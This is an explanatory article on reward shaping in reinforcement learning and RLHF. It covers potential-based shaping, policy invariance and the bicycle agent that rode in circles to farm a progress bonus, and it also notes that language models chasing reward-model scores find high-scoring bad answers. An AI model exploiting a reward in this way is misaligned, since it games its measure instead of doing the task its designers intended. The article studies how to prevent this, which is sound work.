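# Reward density and reward shaping in learning from human feedback: which changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged

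## Rewards, optimal policies, and sparse, dense, binary and graded signals

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. This is how robots have learned to walk and programs have learned to play board games, and it is part of how today's large language models have learned.

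The designer of a learning system has to decide what to reward, and the obvious choice often makes learning slow. If a chess program gets 1 for a win and 0 for everything else, it may play for a very long time before it gets any reward. Engineers therefore add small bonuses for progress, replace pass-or-fail with a graded score, or judge every step instead of the final result. In the 1990s they mostly wrote such bonuses by hand. Later they took rewards from people who watched the system, then from models trained on people's comparisons (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), and now, for language models, often from an automatic check of the answer.

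A system trained on a changed reward may learn to behave differently than it would have under the original. Some changes are provably harmless in this respect, but which ones depends on what the training maximises and how "harmless" is defined.

### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step, an agent in state s chooses an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. Each such transition carries a reward R(s, a, s′), which may be zero. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to a final one.

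What the agent should maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards over the episode with later rewards discounted:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step later is worth nine tenths as much.

A small example world has two ordinary states, A and B, and a final state G, with γ = 0.9. From A the agent can only move to B. From B it can move back to A or on to G, where the episode ends. The move B→G gives a reward of 1, and the other two moves give 0. An agent that starts in A and goes through B straight to G gets a return of 0.9. If it goes back to A once along the way, it collects 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the detour lowers its return to 0.9³ = 0.729 even though no move carries a penalty.

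Three further quantities describe how good a situation is under a given policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give them in compact form. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows the policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in s and follows the policy after that, so that

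Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The advantage is the difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). It measures how much better an action is than what the policy does on average in that state. (The letter A for the advantage always comes with its brackets; a bare A is the state in the small world.)

Averaging V over the possible starting states gives a policy's expected return, a single number by which all policies can be ranked. A policy with the highest expected return is optimal. Several policies can tie for the highest, so people usually speak of the set of optimal policies.

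Most training of language models uses policy gradients. A policy gradient method runs the current policy and calculates, for each action taken, which small change in the policy's parameters would make that action more likely. It then moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to how well the action turned out, usually measured by the advantage. This makes better-than-average actions more likely and worse-than-average actions less likely.

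### A language model as an agent

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. There are two ways to fit this into the scheme above, and *CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes both.

One can treat the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action. The episode then ends after one step, so there are no transitions to further states and no later rewards to discount. Researchers call this the bandit view, after the slot machine known as a one-armed bandit.

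One can instead treat each token as an action. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the transition deterministically appends the chosen token. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that language model training usually sets γ = 1 here because the unit that matters is the finished answer.

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, whether we treat the whole answer or each token as an action. The two views differ in where a reward can go. An episode with one action has room for only one reward, so the feedback is sparse by construction, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes. On the token view, a reward can follow every token, and a bonus can be attached to intermediate states.

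Practitioners have mixed the two views. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q* that the classical method learns a reward for whole answers, assigns it to the last token, and then optimises token by token. They regard this as a contradiction. It is at least a reason to check which view a claim about language-model rewards depends on.

### Rewards fitted to comparisons, and the KL penalty

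For many tasks nobody can write down the reward, but people can say which of two answers to the same prompt is better. A reward model turns these judgements into numbers. It is typically a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single score r(x, y) for an answer y to a prompt x.

To fit the scores, developers need an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

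P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the data. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so, as Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the zero point of the scale.

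When each token is treated as a step, the same formula holds, with each answer's score replaced by the sum of its token rewards. Rafailov and colleagues give both versions.

A reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a system that pursues its score without restraint tends to find answers that score well and are bad. The standard precaution is to charge the model for moving away from a reference model π_ref, normally the model as it was before this stage of training. The objective becomes

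maximise E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

Here E[r] is the expected reward of the answers that π produces. The KL divergence is the average, over those answers, of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as π puts more probability on answers that the reference model seldom gives. A larger weight β keeps π closer to the reference model, where it started, and leaves less room to increase the reward.

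As a second example, suppose a prompt has exactly three possible answers. The reference model gives them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Leaving the model unchanged gives an expected reward of 0.5 with zero divergence, so the objective is 0.5. Always giving the third answer raises the reward to 2, but the divergence is then log(1/0.1), about 2.30, so the objective is 2 − 2.30β. This is 1.77 at β = 0.1, well above 0.5, but falls to −0.30 at β = 1, which is worse than leaving the model unchanged. The best policy lies between these two and has an exact formula.

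The penalty can be split into one term per token, so a run that gives its reward only at the end still has a small term at every step. However, according to Lambert, many training runs that reward automatically checked answers have dropped the penalty entirely.

### How often a reward arrives, and how finely it distinguishes

A reward is sparse if it arrives only at the end or at rare events, and dense if it arrives at many steps. It is binary if it takes two values, such as 0 and 1, and graded if it takes many. Sparse and dense rewards can each be binary or graded, which gives four kinds of signal.

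| | Binary | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | A check of the final answer: 1 if correct, 0 if not | A reward model's score for the finished answer |
| Dense | A mark of right or wrong on each step of a solution | An estimate, after each step, of the progress made so far |

The first cell holds verifiable rewards, the kind Liu and colleagues use. The small world with states A, B and G belongs there too, since its only nonzero reward is the 1 on the last move. The example with three answers is sparse and graded.

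The two cells in the lower row are easy to confuse. A process reward scores single steps, and Lambert stresses that its labels concern whether a step is correct, which is different from whether it advances the solution. A student who writes five true but useless identities gets five marks for correctness but has made no progress. (In practice the labels often include a third value for neutral steps, so "binary" is a slight simplification.) For the progress cell, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes GRPO-VPS, a method that splits the answer into segments and tracks the probability of the correct final answer at each boundary. A segment counts as progress if it raises this probability.

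The name "outcome reward model" can also mislead. Such a model learns from one label per answer, correct or incorrect, so its training signal is sparse and binary. But it is usually built to output a probability of eventual success at every token, and using those probabilities as rewards along the way would give a dense, graded signal.

Papers use these words inconsistently, especially "dense". *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses it for a score based on edit distance, the number of single-symbol changes that separate the output from the target, while acknowledging that this score gives no reward for individual tokens. It also uses the word for a judge that gives partial credit for intermediate reasoning. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026), where a model must put the pieces of a document back in order, the "dense"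 reward gives partial credit for a partly correct ordering and the "sparse" one rewards only a perfect match. Both rewards arrive once, at the end, so the comparison is between a graded and a binary reward and does not show whether more frequent rewards help.

Some evidence suggests that the two properties also have different effects. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) trained a model on multi-turn retail tasks with several versions of one reward. A fine score spread uniformly over the turns gave a mean result of 0.563 on held-out tasks. Coarsening the score to three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) gave 0.560, while concentrating the fine score on particular turns gave 0.510. The distribution over turns therefore mattered more in this experiment than the number of levels. Each version was run with five random seeds, and results vary by about 0.1 from seed to seed, so I would not rely on the exact sizes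 of these differences.

### What "unchanged" can mean

Policy invariance means that a change to the reward leaves the policy unchanged. The term has three senses, and a change can satisfy one without satisfying another.

Two different rewards can have the same optimal policies. In the example with three answers, if there is no KL penalty, changing the rewards from 0, 1, 2 to 0, 1, 5 leaves the best policy unchanged, which is to always give the third answer. The best-known change that preserves the optimal policies in every environment is potential-based shaping. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where the potential Φ assigns a number to each state.

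A stricter condition is that two rewards rank all policies in the same order, which the change from 2 to 5 does not meet. A policy that always gives the second answer earns 1 under both the old and new rewards. One that gives the first answer 60% of the time and the third 40% earns 0.8 on average under the old rewards and 2 under the new ones, so the order of the two policies flips. Multiplying all three rewards by 10, or adding 5 to each, would have kept all policies in the same order. Because real training rarely reaches an optimal policy, Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole order, not only the optimal policies. Where the objective includes a KL penalty, both the stricter condition and the weaker one apply to the expected reward minus the penalty.

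Finally, two rewards may produce the same training updates. Whether they do depends on the algorithm as well as on the rewards. Suppose a plain policy-gradient method weights each sampled answer by its raw reward, and someone adds 5 to all rewards. Every sampled answer now gets an extra push upwards, even one that used to earn 0. Averaged over all the answers the model might give, the extra pushes cancel, because the probabilities must still sum to one. The updates are therefore the same on average but individually noisier. If the method first subtracts the mean reward of the answers sampled for the prompt, the added 5 disappears and the updates are identical.

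Two rewards can produce the same training updates but rank policies differently. GRPO, a method now common for language models, subtracts the mean reward of each prompt's group of answers and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Multiplying the rewards for only one prompt by 10 therefore leaves training unchanged, because the division removes the factor. But a policy that does well on that prompt can now have a higher average reward than a policy that does better on all the others.

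## The 1990s: bonuses that taught the wrong behaviour, and the theorem on harmless ones

The term "shaping" comes from animal training. In a Skinner box, an animal learns to press a lever that releases food. A trainer who waits for the first accidental press may wait a long time. *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Laud, 2004) explains that the animal learns the full behaviour sooner if it is also fed for approaching the lever. The psychologist B. F. Skinner had studied this kind of "successive approximation" in a 1938 book, but he did not shape a response by hand until 1943, in a Minneapolis flour mill, according to *A day of great illumination* (Peterson, 2004).

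*Shaping* (Parr, 2024) describes a dog learning to fetch slippers. The trainer first rewards it for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. The trainer gradually changes what earns a reward because a dog that kept getting a biscuit for every visit to the closet might never bother with the slippers. When computer scientists borrowed the idea, they often wrote the small rewards into a fixed reward function, so the learner kept receiving them for as long as training lasted.

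### Shaping reaches the robots

In a 1996 survey quoted by Laud, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore found that many reinforcement learning techniques worked on small problems but very few worked on larger ones. They concluded that learning systems needed to start with some prior knowledge. A shaping reward is a convenient way to supply it because every reinforcement learner already accepts rewards.

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) lists several early applications of shaping. Gullapalli and Barto (1992) trained a robot to press keys on a keyboard. Dorigo and Colombetti (1994) used shaping to teach a robot a predefined, animal-like behaviour; Laud describes their method as a way to turn a trainer's suggestions into a control strategy. Mataric (1994) trained a group of mobile robots to forage. She rewarded several goals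 instead of one and added what she called progress estimators, which give a robot feedback on partial progress towards a goal.

The designers had to choose these bonuses by judgement, and a bonus that looks like a reasonable hint can give more reward than completing the task.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known case comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to learn to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. The agent used Sarsa(λ), which updates its estimates of the action values Q as the agent acts. It had to learn to balance and steer towards the goal at the same time, because it could not reach the goal if it fell over.

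In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. They reported this in a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, adding that such behaviour was "actually rewarded" by the reward function. On one half of each circle the bicycle approaches the goal and earns the bonus, and on the other half it moves away without penalty. If the bonus is proportional to the distance gained and the goal is far off, a circle with a radius of 20 metres earns credit for about 40 metres of approach per lap, although the bicycle ends the lap no closer than it began.

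Laud reports that Randløv and Alstrøm tuned their shaping function by hand to get an appropriate trade-off between balance and direction. Hand-tuning worked for the bicycle task, but it doesn't provide a rule for designing shaping functions for other tasks.

Klassen reduces the problem to four states in a row with the goal at the end. Each move forward or back gives a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which gives 100. There is no discounting. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 to each of the three forward moves before the last. Without the bonus, a step forward and a step back give −2 in total. With it, they give 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can increase its total reward without limit by going back and forth.

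The same thing happens with discounting. In the small world from the previous section (γ = 0.9, and a reward of 1 for the move from B to G), suppose a designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for every move from A to B, since that move brings the agent closer to G. An agent that goes straight to the goal now gets

0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4.

An agent that shuttles between A and B forever collects the bonus on every second move, and each payment is worth 0.9² = 0.81 times the one before:

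0.5 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.5/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.63.

The optimal policy has changed from finishing to never finishing. A better algorithm would not fix this, because even one that learned perfectly from these rewards would learn the useless behaviour.

### The theorem of 1999

In both examples the agent gets a bonus for progress and keeps it after undoing the progress. The obvious remedy is to charge for the way back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out exactly what the charge has to be. Their answer is potential-based shaping, in which the designer can choose the potential Φ freely:

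F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent thus receives the (discounted) potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. They proved that the same policies are optimal with the reward R + F as with R alone. This holds even if the designer knows nothing about the environment and Φ is a poor guess.

For γ < 1 and a finite number of states, the theorem needs no further conditions on the environment. For γ = 1, Klassen lists two. There must be an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and in which it earns no further reward, and every policy must reach that state with probability 1 from every starting state. Otherwise the undiscounted sum of rewards may grow forever, and comparing policies by their returns makes no sense. Klassen's row of four states does not strictly meet the second condition, because an agent can move back and forth in it forever. The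 potential of the absorbing state should be 0. With γ = 1 this doesn't limit the designer, because adding the same constant to all potentials leaves the differences between them unchanged.

In the small world, let the potential Φ be 0.5 in B and 0 in A and G. The move from A to B then earns a bonus of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and either move out of B earns a bonus of −0.5.

| Reward | A→B | B→A | B→G | Return for finishing at once | Return for looping forever |
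|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Bonus of 0.5 for A→B | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.63 |
| Potential Φ(B) = 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |

The deduction of 0.5 comes one step after the bonus, so its discounted value from A is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. This exactly cancels the bonus, and the loop again earns nothing. The agent also loses 0.5 when it leaves B for the goal. Without this deduction, finishing would be worth 1.35 from A, and the bonus would favour some policies over others.

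For the bicycle, a natural potential is minus the distance to the goal. On each circle, the agent then gains reward as it rides toward the goal and loses it again as it rides away.

### Why the shaping cancels out

One proof follows a single episode through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. With the usual discounting, the shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

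The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The second contributes +γ²Φ(s₂) and the third −γ²Φ(s₂). Every potential along the way cancels like this, and after T steps only the two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the episode ends in a final state with potential 0, the first of these terms is zero. If the episode goes on forever and γ < 1, the term shrinks towards zero. Either way the total is −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot influence because it depends only on where the episode started.

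In Klassen's row of states, the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal's potential is also 9. (Subtracting 9 from all of them would give the goal a potential of 0 and change nothing else.) Shaping adds 9 to the total reward of every route from the first state to the goal. The direct route earns 97 without shaping and 106 with it, and a route with one unnecessary step back and forth earns 95 and 104.

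Potential-based shaping lowers the return of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, so it preserves the ranking of all policies, not just the optimal ones. It therefore also meets the stricter condition from the previous section.

A second proof starts from the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the values of the actions that can follow it. Write Q*(s, a) for the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. Then

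Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

The middle terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the shaping reward F. So if Q′ stands for Q* − Φ, the line becomes

Q′(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′) + γ max Q′(s′, a′)].

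This is the Bellman equation of the task with the shaped reward. Only the optimal action values of a task satisfy its Bellman equation, so Q′ must be the optimal action values under shaping:

Q′(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s).

The last step of the argument comes from the solutions to a Stanford University problem session on the theorem. The best action in s is the one with the highest Q′, and subtracting Φ(s) cannot change which action that is, because Φ(s) is the same for all actions in s.

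The formula holds in the small world. In B, finishing is worth 1 under the original reward, and going back to A before finishing is worth 0.9² = 0.81. With Φ(B) = 0.5, the two values become 0.5 and 0.31. Both drop by 0.5, so the gap between them remains 0.19.

Klassen adds that the identity holds for any fixed policy, optimal or not, so shaping subtracts Φ(s) from both the policy's Q and its V. A policy that falls short of the optimum under the shaped reward therefore falls short by the same amount under the original one, which makes shaping safe even for a learner that stops before it reaches the optimum. The two subtractions cancel in the advantage Q − V, so an algorithm that knew the exact advantages would make the same updates with and without shaping. Shaping can make a difference to real algorithms because they have to estimate the advantages from experience.

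### Any other bonus can mislead somewhere

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a shaping reward F does not have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any potential Φ, then adding it makes the wrong policy optimal for some environment and original reward, and the proof constructs such a case. Lu and colleagues give a version for games with several players, modelled on the original. With one player, it reduces to the following.

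Take three states s₁, s₂ and s₃, and let the episode end in s₃. From s₁ the agent can go straight to s₃ or make a detour through s₂. Compare the shaping rewards on the two routes:

Δ = F(s₁, s₂) + γF(s₂, s₃) − F(s₁, s₃).

If F came from a potential with Φ(s₃) = 0, the shaping reward would total −Φ(s₁) on both routes, and Δ would be zero. Conversely, if Δ were zero for every choice of s₁ and s₂, then Φ(s) = −F(s, s₃) would be a potential that produces F. A shaping reward that has no potential must therefore give different totals on the two routes for some pair of states. For that pair, an original reward of Δ/2 for the direct move and 0 for all other moves has a different best route once shaping is added. If Δ is positive, the direct route is better by Δ/2 under the original reward, but shaping adds Δ more to the detour than to the direct route, so the detour becomes better by Δ/2. If Δ is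 negative, the same argument works with the routes exchanged.

Suppose the agent gets the same bonus of 0.5 for moving from A to B in another environment, where the route through B earns nothing else and the agent can also move directly from A to G for a reward of 0.25. Here Δ = 0.5. The direct route is better without the bonus (0.25 against 0), but the route through B is better with it (0.5 against 0.25). The bonus changes the best route without creating an endless loop, so a rule against loops would not have been enough.

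(Shaping rewards may also depend on the action itself. If F pays more for one of two actions that lead to the same next state, a slightly higher original reward for the other action is enough to produce a conflict.)

Despite this converse, a bonus without a potential can still be harmless in some tasks. In the original small world, where the only way to G leads through B, a bonus b for moving from A to B makes looping worth b/0.19 and finishing worth b + 0.9. Looping is better only if b exceeds about 0.21. A bonus of 0.2 would have been harmless, because finishing is worth 1.1 and looping about 1.05. The margin is thin, though, and a designer can calculate it only with full knowledge of the moves and rewards. Ng and colleagues say that other transformations may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. For a single known task, the set of harmless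 changes is larger, and Skalse and colleagues later described it in full.

Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is the one other change that is safe everywhere, because it scales all returns alike. A designer can combine this with shaping. The shaping reward can also be any size, because a potential multiplied by 10 is still a potential. With an ordinary bonus, the size can determine whether the policy is useful or useless, as the threshold of 0.21 shows.

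Adding a constant to the reward for each move is harmless when each policy earns exactly one reward, as in the example with three answers. When the agent can influence how long an episode lasts, the constant may change which policy is best. If every move in the small world earned an extra 0.2, looping forever would be worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, more than the 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.28 for finishing at once.

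### The best potential is the answer itself

The theorem permits any potential, including unhelpful ones. In the small world, let Φ(A) = 5 and let the potential be 0 elsewhere. From B, going back to A now earns 4.5 at once, while moving on to the goal earns 1. The agent will lose the 4.5 again on its next move, so moving on to the goal remains optimal. But an agent that has not yet learned what happens after A is likely to go back to A.

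Ng and colleagues proposed to choose the potential as close as possible to V*(s), the expected return from s under an optimal policy. If Φ equals V* exactly, the expected reward for taking action a in state s becomes

E[R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′)] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

This is the advantage of the action under an optimal policy. It is zero for the best actions and negative for all others. The agent no longer has to work out how an early move affects a reward many steps later, because it can tell from the first reward after a move whether the move was a mistake.

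In the small world V*(A) = 0.9, V*(B) = 1 and V*(G) = 0. With these values as potentials, A→B and B→G both earn 0, while B→A earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19. An agent that always picks the action with the highest immediate reward therefore goes straight to the goal. The original reward didn't distinguish between the actions in A, and the simple bonus of 0.5 made the loop attractive to this agent.

Anyone who knows V* has in effect solved the task and does not need a learning algorithm. As Lu and colleagues point out, a designer without a model of the environment cannot compute V* and must use a good approximation. The idea still helps in designing shaping rewards, because estimating how far a position is from success is easier than deciding directly how many points a robot should get for turning left near a doorway. Subtracting the estimates for successive positions then gives the reward for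 each move.

### Two grid worlds

Ng and colleagues tested such estimates in two simple environments, and Klassen describes the set-ups.

In one, the agent moves on a square grid from one corner to the opposite one. At each step it tries to go north, south, east or west. The move succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent goes in a random direction. Each step gives a reward of −1 with no discounting (γ = 1), so the best policy is the quickest one. This reward is dense because it arrives at every step, but it is the same for all moves, so it doesn't help the agent choose a direction until the agent has learned how long the remaining journey takes. The random moves also ensure that every policy eventually reaches the goal, which the theorem requires when γ = 1.

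The potential comes from a rough calculation. Trying to move towards the goal brings the agent about 0.8 squares closer on average, so a distance of d squares takes about d/0.8 steps. Distance here is Manhattan distance, which counts horizontal and vertical moves. Each step costs 1, which gives

Φ₀(s) = −(distance from s to the goal)/0.8.

On a 10-by-10 grid, for instance, the start and goal corners are 18 moves apart, and the potential is −22.5 at the start and 0 at the goal.

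A step that brings the agent one square closer raises the potential by 1.25, so its reward changes from −1 to +0.25. A step in the wrong direction earns −2.25. Away from the edges of the grid, and counting the random moves, an attempt to move closer earns 0 on average and an attempt to move away earns −2. The argument about V* also gives 0 for a good action. The estimate is slightly off at the edges because the random moves don't balance out there.

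The experiments compared learning without shaping, with Φ₀, and with half of Φ₀. Halving the potential is a useful test because a designer who gets the direction of progress right may well get the scale wrong. The halved potential gives an average reward of −0.5 for attempts to move closer and −1.5 for attempts to move away, so the immediate difference between a good and a bad move is half as large as with Φ₀ but still has the right sign.

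In the other environment the agent has to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The right direction from a given square now depends on which flags the agent already has, so the state has to include them. The potential measures progress by subgoals:

Φ₀(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5)/5) × t,

where n is the number of subgoals already reached and t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal. There are five stretches to cover, four to the flags and one to the goal, and the 0.5 treats the agent as being halfway through the current one. If t is a fixed number, the potential is constant between flags and rises by t/5 with each new flag. With t = 50 the agent would get a bonus of 10 per flag. This shaping reward is sparse, in contrast to the distance-based one, which responds to every move. The experiments also included a second, more finely tuned estimate of the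 remaining time, Φ₁, alongside learning without shaping.

The agent can collect the bonus for each flag only once, because the state records the flags it has picked up. If it could collect the bonus repeatedly, the bonus could teach it the wrong behaviour. If the potential had depended only on the agent's position, the agent would have lost the bonus on leaving the square with the flag.

Ng and colleagues plotted learning curves for the different potentials, and Laud summarises the results as a demonstration that shaping accelerated learning. Both environments suit the method because a few lines of arithmetic are enough to estimate V*, which is not the case for a bicycle or a walking robot. Laud also notes that the 1999 paper contains no analytical result about speed and leaves largely open which shaping rewards help an agent reach an optimal policy sooner and which delay it.

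## From 2003: how shaping speeds learning, and when its guarantee holds

Shaping can greatly speed up learning when rewards are sparse. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 only after 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options. An agent that guesses succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, or about once in a million attempts. Failed attempts all return 0, so the agent can't tell an attempt with 19 correct choices from one with none. If every correct choice earned a small reward immediately, the agent would have to make each mistake only once. Even if a mistake ended the attempt, the agent would succeed by attempt 21.

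### What theory says shaping can save

A thesis, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), derives a similar gap for a chain of states, with a stretch of length n₁ towards the goal and one of length n₂ away from it. With the sparse reward alone, the expected learning effort is at least 2^n₁ − 1. An exploration bonus, an extra reward for visiting states the agent has seldom seen, lowers this to n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2). If the agent also learns a shaping reward from its own successes, the effort is at most n₁ + n₂ + 2. For n₁ = n₂ = 20, these figures are about a million, 840 and 42. The learned shaping reward needs the exploration bonus because the agent has no success to learn from until it first reaches the goal.

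*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises Laud and DeJong's general explanation, from 2003, of how shaping speeds learning. They define the reward horizon as the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. If shaping makes this horizon short, learning time is polynomial in the size of a critical region of the environment and does not depend on the rest.

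*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed analysis. It modifies UCBVI, an algorithm that adds an exploration bonus to each reward and shrinks the bonus as the agent repeats an action. The modified algorithm is given a rough estimate Ṽ(s) of the optimal value V*(s). The estimate may be too low by at most a known factor β, so V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) for every state. The algorithm uses Ṽ to scale the bonuses and caps the estimated value of each state at βṼ(s).

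The cap lets the agent skip parts of the environment. If Ṽ(s) = 0.2 and β = 1.5, the state s cannot be worth more than 0.3. Once the agent has found a route worth 0.5, it doesn't need to explore s or any state it can reach only through s. In a maze where the agent starts in the middle, a good estimate can rule out the half without the goal.

Gupta and colleagues measure the saving by the regret, the total return the agent loses over T attempts by not yet acting optimally. Up to a logarithmic factor, the leading term of their bound is proportional to

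H·β·Ṽ_max·√(n·|A|·T),

where H is the length of an episode, Ṽ_max the highest estimate, |A| the number of actions, and n the number of states that Ṽ cannot rule out. In the standard bound, n counts all states. Ruling out half of them therefore reduces this term by about 30%, and ruling out 99% reduces it by 90%.

In their simulations, the gains were large in a maze with two corridors, only one of which led to the goal. They were much smaller in a single corridor, where there was little to rule out. Estimates with β = 1.2 or 1.5 worked about equally well, but very inaccurate estimates slowed learning, especially where only a few paths led to the goal.

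This is strong evidence that prior knowledge can save time, but it is not a result about potential-based shaping, because Gupta and colleagues never add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. Their method also requires βṼ(s) to be at least the true value of each state on the best route; otherwise, the cap may keep the learner from finding that route. The 1999 theorem does not need this condition. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) notes that little theory of any kind spells out the gains from shaping.

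### Shaping as a different starting point

What the potential-based bonus does to a learner became clearer with a four-page note by Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. He considered Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated action values. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm calculates the error

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

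and adds αδ to Q(s, a), where α is the learning rate.

Compare two learners that go through the same experiences. One receives the shaping reward and has the table Q′. The other receives only the original reward, but its table Q starts higher by the potential, so that Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) at the outset. The error of the shaped learner is

δ′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q′(s′, a′) − Q′(s, a).

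Now replace Q′ by Q − Φ. The maximum over actions in s′ drops by Φ(s′), which is the same for every action, so

δ′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − γΦ(s′) − Q(s, a) + Φ(s) = δ.

Both learners change their tables by the same amount, so the tables still differ by Φ(s) after the update. The same argument applies to every later update.

For example, in the small world, let γ = 0.9, α = 0.5, Φ(B) = 0.5 and Φ(A) = Φ(G) = 0. The shaped learner starts with all action values at 0, while the other starts with 0.5 for both actions in B and 0 elsewhere.

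| Move | Error with shaping, starting from 0 | Error without shaping, starting from Φ |
|---|---|---|
| A→B | 0.45 + 0 − 0 = 0.45 | 0 + 0.45 − 0 = 0.45 |
| B→A | −0.5 + 0.2025 − 0 = −0.2975 | 0 + 0.2025 − 0.5 = −0.2975 |
| A→B | 0.45 + 0 − 0.225 = 0.225 | 0 + 0.45 − 0.225 = 0.225 |
| B→G | 0.5 + 0 − 0 = 0.5 | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

The two learners also behave alike if they choose actions by the differences between the values in a state, because adding Φ(s) to every value leaves those differences unchanged. Most common rules work this way, including always taking the action with the highest value and doing so except for an occasional random move. Wiewiora adds that the result extends to Sarsa, the algorithm used in the bicycle experiment, and to related methods. For a task with a small table of states, he recommends writing the potential into the table and leaving the rewards alone.

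A similar identity holds for algorithms that estimate the value V(s) of each state instead of each action. If V′ = V − Φ, then

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γV′(s′) − V′(s) = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

The right-hand side is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate for s and the new one after one more step. Many policy-gradient methods calculate the advantage of an action from these errors. Shaping leaves their policy updates unchanged as long as the value estimates with and without shaping differ by Φ.

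### What is left for shaping to change

Exact shaping can therefore speed up learning only through the starting values, exploration, approximation or variance.

Starting values affect exploration because early estimates decide which actions the agent tries. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that an agent searching for a goal may need time exponential in the number of states and actions if its values start too low. If they start too high, untried actions look attractive, and the search takes only polynomial time in environments without randomness. Since a potential amounts to a set of starting values, a bad one can make learning very slow even though the optimal policy stays the same.

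An engineer can write any starting values into a table but cannot easily do so in a neural network, where a shaping reward is a convenient substitute. Shaping also changes the function that the network has to fit from V to V − Φ.

In a plain policy-gradient method that weights each action by the return that follows it, shaping changes the variance of the updates but not their average, just as adding a constant to all rewards does. In B, the weights for finishing and for going back first are 1 and 0.81, so an update makes whichever action was taken more likely. With Φ(B) = 0.9, the weights become 0.1 and −0.09, so an update after going back makes that action less likely.

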